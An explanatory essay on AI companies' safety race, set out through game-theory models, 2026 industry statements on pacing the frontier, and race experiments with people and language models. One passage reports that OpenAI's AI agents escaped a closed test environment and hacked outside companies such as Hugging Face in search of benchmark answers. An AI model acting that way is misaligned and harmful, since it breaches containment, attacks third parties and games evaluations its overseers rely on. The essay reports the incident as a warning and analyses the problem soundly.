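# Can binding agreements between AI companies prevent a race on safety when governments fail to coordinate?

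## The question and the basic game

AI companies compete to be first with each more capable system. Safety work takes money, computing power and time that a company could otherwise spend on getting ahead. A safety race is competition in which each company cuts safety work, or speeds up beyond what safety work can match, for fear of falling behind. The usual remedy is a common rule, a limit on development that applies to every competitor. Governments can impose such a rule by law within a country or by treaty between countries. If they fail to, the companies could try to bind themselves with a contract that a court or arbitrator enforces.

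The case for contracts starts with how slowly governments act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a sentient tree who needs a full day to say hello. Three months later, Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, said US legislation was unlikely before the end of the year. The House of Representatives was about to leave for the November elections, military spending was likely to come first afterwards, and President Trump had dismissed warnings of existential danger as fabrications. A contract needs the consent of only a handful of companies and can take effect the day they sign. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asked what the practical difficulty is supposed to be, given that four of the people caught up in the race themselves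 call AI a huge and imminent risk to humanity.

Others doubt that companies should set the limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader. Trust between rivals is also an issue. Experts cited in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) say the companies want a neutral, government-backed body because it could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A contract between companies would have to provide both verification and enforcement privately.

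### Why both firms cut

Two firms, A and B, build rival AI systems. Each decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to keep its safety effort or cut it. If only one firm cuts, it gets ahead and takes most of the prize, the commercial reward for leading. If both cut, neither gains a lead and both have less safe systems. The payoffs below cover everything a firm cares about, both profit and the risk of disaster. The figures are invented, and the argument depends mostly on their ranking.

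| | B keeps safety effort | B cuts safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safety effort** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 9 |
| **A cuts safety effort** | A gets 9, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B keeps, A gets 6 by keeping and 9 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 2 by keeping and 4 by cutting. So A does better by cutting whatever B does, by 3 if B keeps and by 2 if B cuts. B faces the same payoffs, so it cuts too. Each gets 4, although each would have got 6 if both had kept.

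An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Both firms cutting is an equilibrium, because a firm that switched back to keeping on its own would drop from 4 to 2. Both keeping is not one, because either firm could go from 6 to 9 by cutting. If only one firm cuts, the other can go from 2 to 4 by cutting too. Both cutting is therefore the only equilibrium, even though each firm would get 6 instead of 4 if both kept. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners whom the police question separately. Each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

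This can happen even if neither firm is reckless. Both may worry a great deal about disaster, which is one reason they prefer 6 to 4, and still cut. Reassurance does not help either. If B could prove that it was going to keep, A would no longer risk ending up with 2, but A's gain from cutting would rise from 2 to 3.

The problem is much milder if a firm that cuts alone gets 5 instead of 9, perhaps because the added danger of an accident offsets most of its gain. A firm whose rival keeps then does best to keep too, since 6 beats 5. Both keeping becomes an equilibrium, but both cutting remains one, because a firm that keeps alone still gets 2. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each firm will keep if it has good reason to believe that the other will.

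It is hard to tell from public statements which of these two games the AI companies are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* said that AI may be safer if all companies slow down together, but that a company that slows alone risks defeat. That is true of both games. They differ in whether a company would still speed up if it knew that its rivals had slowed, and executives who say that they cannot slow down alone have not answered that question. The answer affects how any agreement should be designed, because good monitoring might be enough in an assurance game, while in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to penalize companies that cut safety. The example keeps the 9 from here on because the prisoner's dilemma is the harder case.

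The table also leaves out time. Real companies can watch each other and revise their choices as they go. The economists Fudenberg and Koh model firms that each want everyone to stop but don't want to stop first. If a firm learns only slowly that its rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium. If it learns fast enough, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. So the same companies, competing for the same prize, may race or hold back depending on how quickly they can see what the others are doing.

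### Promises, self-enforcing agreements and contracts

Reports about AI companies that "agree" on safety often run together three different things.

A public promise is one company's statement of what it will do, and it changes the payoffs only to the extent that breaking it would hurt the company's reputation. Suppose A has promised to maintain its safety effort and would lose 1 in goodwill by breaking that promise. Cutting safety then brings A 8 instead of 9 if B maintains its effort, and 3 instead of 4 if B cuts. A would get only 6 and 2 in those cases by keeping its promise, so it still cuts. A promise restrains a company only if the loss of reputation outweighs the gain from cutting.

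A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps without a court, because the other parties' reactions would leave it worse off if it broke the agreement. This works only if the firms meet repeatedly. If A cuts today, it gains 3, but if B responds by cutting in every later round, A gets 4 instead of 6 each time. After two such rounds, A's losses exceed its gain, provided that those rounds take place and A cares about them as much as about today. A company that expects the next system to decide the race has less to fear from retaliation.

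A binding agreement is a contract whose breach a court or arbitrator can punish, so the punishment does not depend on the rival being willing or able to retaliate. If A owed a penalty of 4 for cutting safety, it would end up with 5 against a rival that keeps the agreement, less than the 6 it would get by keeping it too. Whether this deters A depends on whether anyone would detect the breach, whether a judge would recognise it as one, and whether the penalty is large enough to outweigh a prize that may be enormous.

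An earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Coordinated Pausing*, sets out a similar range of options. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if they found any. In the loosest version, the pause is voluntary and rests on public pressure. In the second, developers agree collectively to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor evaluates the models of several developers, and all of those developers pause if any model fails. The strictest version makes testing and pausing a legal duty. A collective agreement could be self-enforcing or binding, depending on whether the developers write it as a contract with penalties. *Coordinated Pausing* concludes that the approach is promising but faces practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law.

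Any of these arrangements can set a minimum for safety effort, a limit on speed, or both. A minimum might require a fixed share of computing power for safety research, or a set of tests before release. A speed limit might require a company to wait before it uses a new model to build the next one. Racing means developing as fast as possible, and pacing means developing only as fast as safety work can keep up. Neither kind of term is enough by itself to guarantee pacing. A company can meet a spending minimum and still develop faster than its safety researchers can follow, and a company under a speed limit can use the extra weeks for product work. In the table, "cut" covers both lowering safety effort and developing faster than safety work can keep up.

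### What the companies said in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in AI development. Felstead (2026) replied in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, where they were looking for benchmark answers.

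A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In the industry, "the frontier" means the most capable systems at any time. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control them, and that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point.

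More than 1,200 people had signed within about a day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of the combined staff of Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, according to figures reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Mowshowitz found Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, but it was a request to a government, and neither company made any commitment to the other. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

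On 12 September Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And a more capable swarm of agents, as badly misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could in his view do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

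- Embedded evaluators: each leading company gives a team of outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Coordination in democracies: the leading companies in democratic countries settle on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

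Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own. Amodei made no commitment on coordination among the companies, which is what a contract would cover. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and the replies came the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 11 a.m. Musk wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. David Sacks, a former Trump official, then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture.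 A company that took up the dare while its rival did not would be choosing the 2 in the table.

Altman's reply led to the only concrete commitment by a second company. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow suit. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. In the messages that Berkowitz quotes, Musk and Hassabis express approval but make no commitment. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said at a briefing that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Kitson's headline on that briefing says that the three companies agreed to collaborate, but the report mentions no contract, penalty or limit on any company's speed. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic,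 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that the September statements were an unlawful agreement to slow down.

The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month, but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores the accord.

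On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also described what Anthropic would do in the meantime, which he called voluntary and unilateral. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) noted that this delay could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

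Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the 14-day wait absurdly inadequate. He assumed that six more generations of Claude might separate the take-off of recursive self-improvement from AI with a critical level of capability, for a total wait of twelve weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, pointed out that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. This gap is roughly what we would expect from the two-firm game, since waiting alone puts a company at a disadvantage that a common rule would remove. But it is weak evidence, because Amodei presented the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step, and a cautious company might start small even without rivals. Anthropic's shares also rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors at least did not see a two-week wait as a serious handicap.

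As of 6 December 2026, no known contract between AI companies set a minimum level of safety effort or a maximum speed.

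## How competition lowers safety effort

The two-firm table shows why both firms cut safety, but its payoffs are invented, so it cannot show how much they would cut or what would make them cut more. Researchers have built models in which the payoffs depend on the number of rivals, the size of the prize and what each company knows about the others. Two experiments have also simulated this kind of race, one with people and one with language models.

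### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's s, and otherwise the AI causes a disaster.

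A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity here measures how much a company loses by coming second, so it can be high even between companies that don't hate each other. The loss is large if the leader takes most of the market.

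The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. If μ is small, a team can easily win by skimping.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount d.

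- Its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing to an equally safe rival is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The expected gain is therefore dse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by d. The expected loss is d/n.

In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ is at least en. More enmity or more teams lowers safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and run a 50 percent risk of disaster, and five teams run an 80 percent risk.

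None of the teams wants this result. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, adds a firm's expected payoffs from its own success and from a rival's. In the two-team example, the total is 0.25 for each team. If both were completely safe, each would get 0.5, but then either could gain by reducing its safety effort slightly, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The surprising result is about information. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

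| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. When every team knows everything and the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety to Δ below the leader's. This is worth doing until the leader's safety has fallen to Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams. A leader that is far ahead can be careful, but one with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1 ends up with a safety level of 0.1 and a 90 percent risk of disaster. Teams that don't know they are nearly level have no reason to cut safety that far.

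*Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later paper, complicates this by describing two ways better information could help. A company that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability, and would put in less if it knew the truth. A company that learns it is far behind may drop out of the race.

This matters for an agreement because monitoring produces information. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms stop more readily if they can quickly see that a rival has stopped. Their firms learn what rivals are doing, while Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how capable rivals are, which explains the apparent conflict between the two results. An inspector could reassure rivals by reporting whether a company was keeping to its safety commitments, without revealing how close it was to its next model.

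### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast companies advance AI instead of what precautions they take. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

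In this model, going slower improves safety only by giving a company more time to build up safety knowledge, which lowers the hazard at every later stage. But a slower company also spends more months exposed to the danger of the systems it already has. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The case for pacing therefore depends on safety researchers making good use of the extra time.

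Hazard is the risk of catastrophe per unit of time at a given moment, if none has happened yet. Cumulative hazard is the hazard summed over the whole period. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which corresponds to about an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan uses V for the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard.

How large does V have to be before a company accepts the extra month? Four quantities decide it:

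- N is the number of companies in the race.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a reward loses for each month it arrives later.
- κ measures how much a head start helps a company win the prize. At κ = 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies its odds against a given rival by 2.5.
- π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The rest is value that each company keeps whoever leads, as long as no catastrophe happens.

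Now take N companies that are level with each other, and let one of them consider finishing a month earlier.

1. Its reward comes a month sooner. That is worth a fraction r of its expected payoff.
2. Its chance of winning the prize, which was 1/N, goes up by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplied by the prize and divided by the company's expected payoff, this is a gain of κ(N−1)π/N.
3. The hazard goes up. If every company finished a month earlier, the cumulative hazard would rise by V. This company runs only one of the N projects, so it adds V/N.

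The company prefers the later date if the hazard outweighs the two gains, that is, if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

A common rule slows all N projects together. No company's odds of winning change, so the second step no longer applies, and the whole of V counts because every project slows down. The companies as a group should accept another month of delay whenever V ≥ r.

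Gan's main example has three companies, r = 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. Nr is then 0.75 percent and κ(N−1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. Together they come to about 8.3 percent, so a racing company turns down a month of delay unless it removes at least that much hazard. If the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, a cut of that size in cumulative hazard lowers it by about two percentage points, which a racing company would forgo to finish a month sooner. Under a common rule, the threshold falls to 0.25 percent, which is 33 times lower.

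Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle. The rest comes from each company counting only a third of the hazard it creates, which raises the hurdle from 0.25 to 0.75 percent.

With these inputs, three racing companies spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under the common rule that is best for them as a group, they spend only 0.06 percent on capability research, the period lasts 69 months, and the risk is 6 percent. This nearly halts the research at first, but Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share amounts to substantial computing power after a few years. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months would lower the risk only to 47 percent.

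The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing companies would spend the assumed 50 percent on research. The model calculates how much a common rule would change the outcome if the race fit these assumptions, so the figures are not a forecast. The model also leaves out foreign rivals and income from customers during the takeoff period, and each company chooses one research share and keeps it whatever the others do.

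Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Hurdle for a racing company, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Hurdle under a common rule, per month | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Research share if a head start won no prize | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Research share if each company counted all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 3.1% |
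| Part of the gap in risk that the prize explains, on average | 65% | 44% |

The last row is an average because the result depends on the order of the calculation. In the 75 percent case, removing the prize first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company instead first counts all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize afterwards closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The two forces multiply each other because a company that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every private gain, including the prize.

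At a risk of 25 percent, counting all the hazard matters more than removing the prize for a head start. Below about 12 percent, the example no longer works, because the companies would spend more than half their computing power on research even if a head start won them nothing. This is a problem for the model, since surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites put the median risk at 5 to 10 percent. However, those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, for which one would expect a higher figure.

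The model fixes the share of spending that goes to safety research, so it does not show companies cutting it. If every company in the model had to spend 25 percent on safety instead of 5, racing companies would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, whereas the same safety spending under a common rule would bring it to 4 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects the race to stay as fast under the White House Accord, which sets no speed limit.

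### More companies in the race

Gan's hurdle rises with the number of companies. If the prize is three times the value each company keeps anyway, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two companies, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. Two companies would use 11 percent of their computing power for research and run a 53 percent risk, while four would use 95 percent, the most they could, and run an 81 percent risk.

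Those figures are based on the assumption that adding a company does not by itself make the industry more dangerous at a given speed. If each company adds a fixed amount of hazard, companies do not necessarily race harder when another joins. Total risk still rose in all the cases Gan calculated, from one company to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in disaster.

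They also find that above a critical number of firms, the expected value of AGI to a firm turns from positive to negative, yet the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want a rule that binds their own company.

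The critical number of firms also matters for policy. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. With few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra money on safety, but with many firms it raises the danger. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms. A firm that credibly commits to going slower can lead its rivals to slow down too, though in Gan's model one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

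Armstrong and colleagues found one situation in which extra competitors make things safer. If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', only the weak teams skimp on safety, and with more teams a weak one is less likely to win. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, their formula gives a 3 percent risk of disaster with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. This requires capability to matter far more than risk-taking and rivals not to know each other's capability, but AI companies that publish test scores with each new model give their rivals that information.

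### People in a race

All these models assume that companies calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company in a technology race against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival earned 2.4 units, and the rival earned 0.6. Each player earned 2 if both chose Unsafe and 1 if both chose Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

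At the end, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair.

Over nine rounds, the average length of a game, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. So racing left both players worse off only at the two higher risk levels.

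Participants chose Unsafe in 64 percent of rounds when the maximum was 10 percent, and in 56 percent of rounds at both 60 and 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent would make a difference. They also asked whether participants who liked gambling would choose Unsafe more often, and found no sign that they did.

The clearest other pattern was that players copied their rivals. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

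The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that players take risks for fear of falling behind, is weaker than the evidence that they imitate rivals. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often in some comparisons, but the effect depended on what both players had done in the previous round. It was statistically significant only when the regression also controlled for a player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). In a simpler regression, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, if anything. The findings on imitation and on falling behind both came from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. The imitation finding also does not prove that one Unsafe move causes the next, because both players' choices depend on everything that happened earlier in the race.

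### Language models in the same race

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). For five of the models, they report how often each chose Unsafe at each level of risk, based on ten races per level. The figures for people come from the earlier experiment and leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
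|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The models played differently from one another. GPT-5 nano was cautious at every level of risk, and the Gemini models became more cautious as the risk rose. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4 nano came close to the human average, but unlike people, who mostly reacted to their rival's last move, it hardly responded to that move.

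None of them matched what theory predicts for players who gradually adopt whichever strategy earns most. The theory predicts that Unsafe play would be 99 percent at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. People and most of the models were much less extreme.

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, in which GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of rivals, although Gan's formula would suggest such a rise. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with group size, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of the number of rivals alone.

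The models may also not have understood the game. In a comprehension test, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. Prompt framing also had a large effect. Telling a model to play a risk-loving executive instead of a risk-averse one raised its Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results are therefore more informative about how particular models respond to particular prompts than about races.

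### From the laboratory to companies

Neither experiment can show how much competition lowers safety, because every participant had a competitor. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk and kept the competition the same. To measure the effect of competition, they would have needed some participants to develop the technology alone.

The game also involved a different kind of risk from the one in Gan's model. Only the winner could suffer a setback, and the rival lost nothing when that happened. In Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys what every company has. One of the two reasons each company races is that it disregards the others' losses, and the experiments leave this reason out.

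Real companies differ from the players in other ways. The players were anonymous, spent about 20 minutes on the task and could earn a bonus of at most £5. They could not talk to each other or sign anything, and they had no customers, staff or regulators to answer to. Some of these differences would make companies more careful than the players and others less careful, and we can't tell from the experiments which matter more.

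Direct evidence from the industry is limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company which delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals, and that the incentive to invest in safety is weakest when harm is spread out, slow to appear or hard to trace. In 2023, Anthropic promised to delay development that might be dangerous, but it loosened that promise in February 2026. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) attributes the change to competition. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the physicist Max Tegmark, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, said that all of them "succumb to the incentives". The timing fits that explanation, but a company can have several reasons for weakening a promise.

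### When competition rewards safety

Companies also compete for employees, customers and public trust, and a reputation for safety can help with all three. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and its rivals adopt it so as not to look worse. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

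He still calls the ordinary kind of race "very real". He also admits to a tension in his own strategy. A leading company has the most influence over its rivals, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Some evidence supports him. Anthropic published the first company framework for handling catastrophic risks from AI in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The frameworks have also served as a basis for regulation. Customers may care as well. Axios reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon, although people may have downloaded it for political reasons or out of curiosity.

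*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI developer that sells other firms access to its system, which they use to build products. Those firms bear the cost of the system's mistakes, so they will pay more for a safer one. Stronger competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. But the model does not include competition between developers, and it covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risk.

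That limit probably applies to the race to the top in general. A customer can notice that a chatbot makes things up and switch to another, but nobody can tell from using a product whether its developer took a 1 percent or a 5 percent risk of losing control of it. Most of the people who would suffer from a loss of control are also not customers. Job candidates with technical knowledge may be better judges, which could be why Amodei's best example is about hiring. For the race to the top to work in the two-firm table, it would have to lower the payoff for being the only firm to cut safety from 9 to below 6.

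Another objection is that competitive pressure to be safer reaches companies slowly and unevenly. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta did not publish a safety framework until 17 months after Anthropic. It accepts that competition can push companies to be safer, but says that this does not ensure that all of them act safely. If one careless company could cause a catastrophe, it would not be enough for eleven companies out of twelve to copy the safer practices. It is also easier for a company to publish a framework than to follow it when following it would mean losing its lead.

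Companies can also copy each other in lowering safety standards. After Anthropic loosened its safety framework in February, GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

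## When rivals hold back without a contract

A contract is useful only if the companies would not slow down without one. Neither Gan's model nor Armstrong and colleagues' can show whether they would slow down on their own, because the companies in those models cannot react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can watch each other and change speed at any moment. Unlike in their earlier model, a firm that stops can start again, so it can slow down to see whether its rival follows and speed up if it does not.

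### A race against a safety threshold

In this model, each firm chooses at every moment a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold represents how much capability safety research and public institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen, and the risk at any moment rises or stays the same as the leading firm moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means staying level with the threshold by moving at speed g.

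A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns a profit of e^(αA − βB) at each moment. α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they progress equally. The firms discount future profits at a rate r and care only about profit.

The simplest case is a hazard that jumps from 0 to a constant λ as soon as the leading firm passes the threshold. If both firms pace for one unit of time instead of racing, each ends up with 1 − g less capability, and they avoid a cumulative hazard of λ. Each unit of capability they forgo therefore saves them λ/(1 − g) in hazard. What a firm pays for this depends on its rival:

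- If the rival slows down too, the firm loses α because of its own missing progress and gets β back because of the rival's. The cost is α − β.
- If the rival keeps racing, the firm gets nothing back, and the cost is α.

These costs are changes in the exponent of profit, so we can compare them directly with cumulative hazard. A cost of 0.1 and a cumulative hazard of 0.1 each multiply expected profit by e^(−0.1).

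Setting the saving equal to each cost gives the two cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's Theorem 1:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, λ is the "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the growing hazard.

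If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the lower cutoff is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and the upper cutoff is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Below 0.5, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, even after allowing for the chance of disaster. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, so two profit-seeking firms would not sign a contract to pace. A low hazard to the firms can still be a large danger to everyone else, who would suffer from the disaster without sharing in the profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about such losses would find pacing easier to sustain. If firms don't care about them, the remedy has to come from outside the industry.

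When the hazard is above 1, a leading firm does better to hold back for a while, even against a rival that never slows down. It is then not an equilibrium for both to race forever, and firms can hold back without a contract. A company that thinks its next model would probably destroy it is in this situation. An agreement could therefore change the outcome only for hazards between 0.5 and 1.

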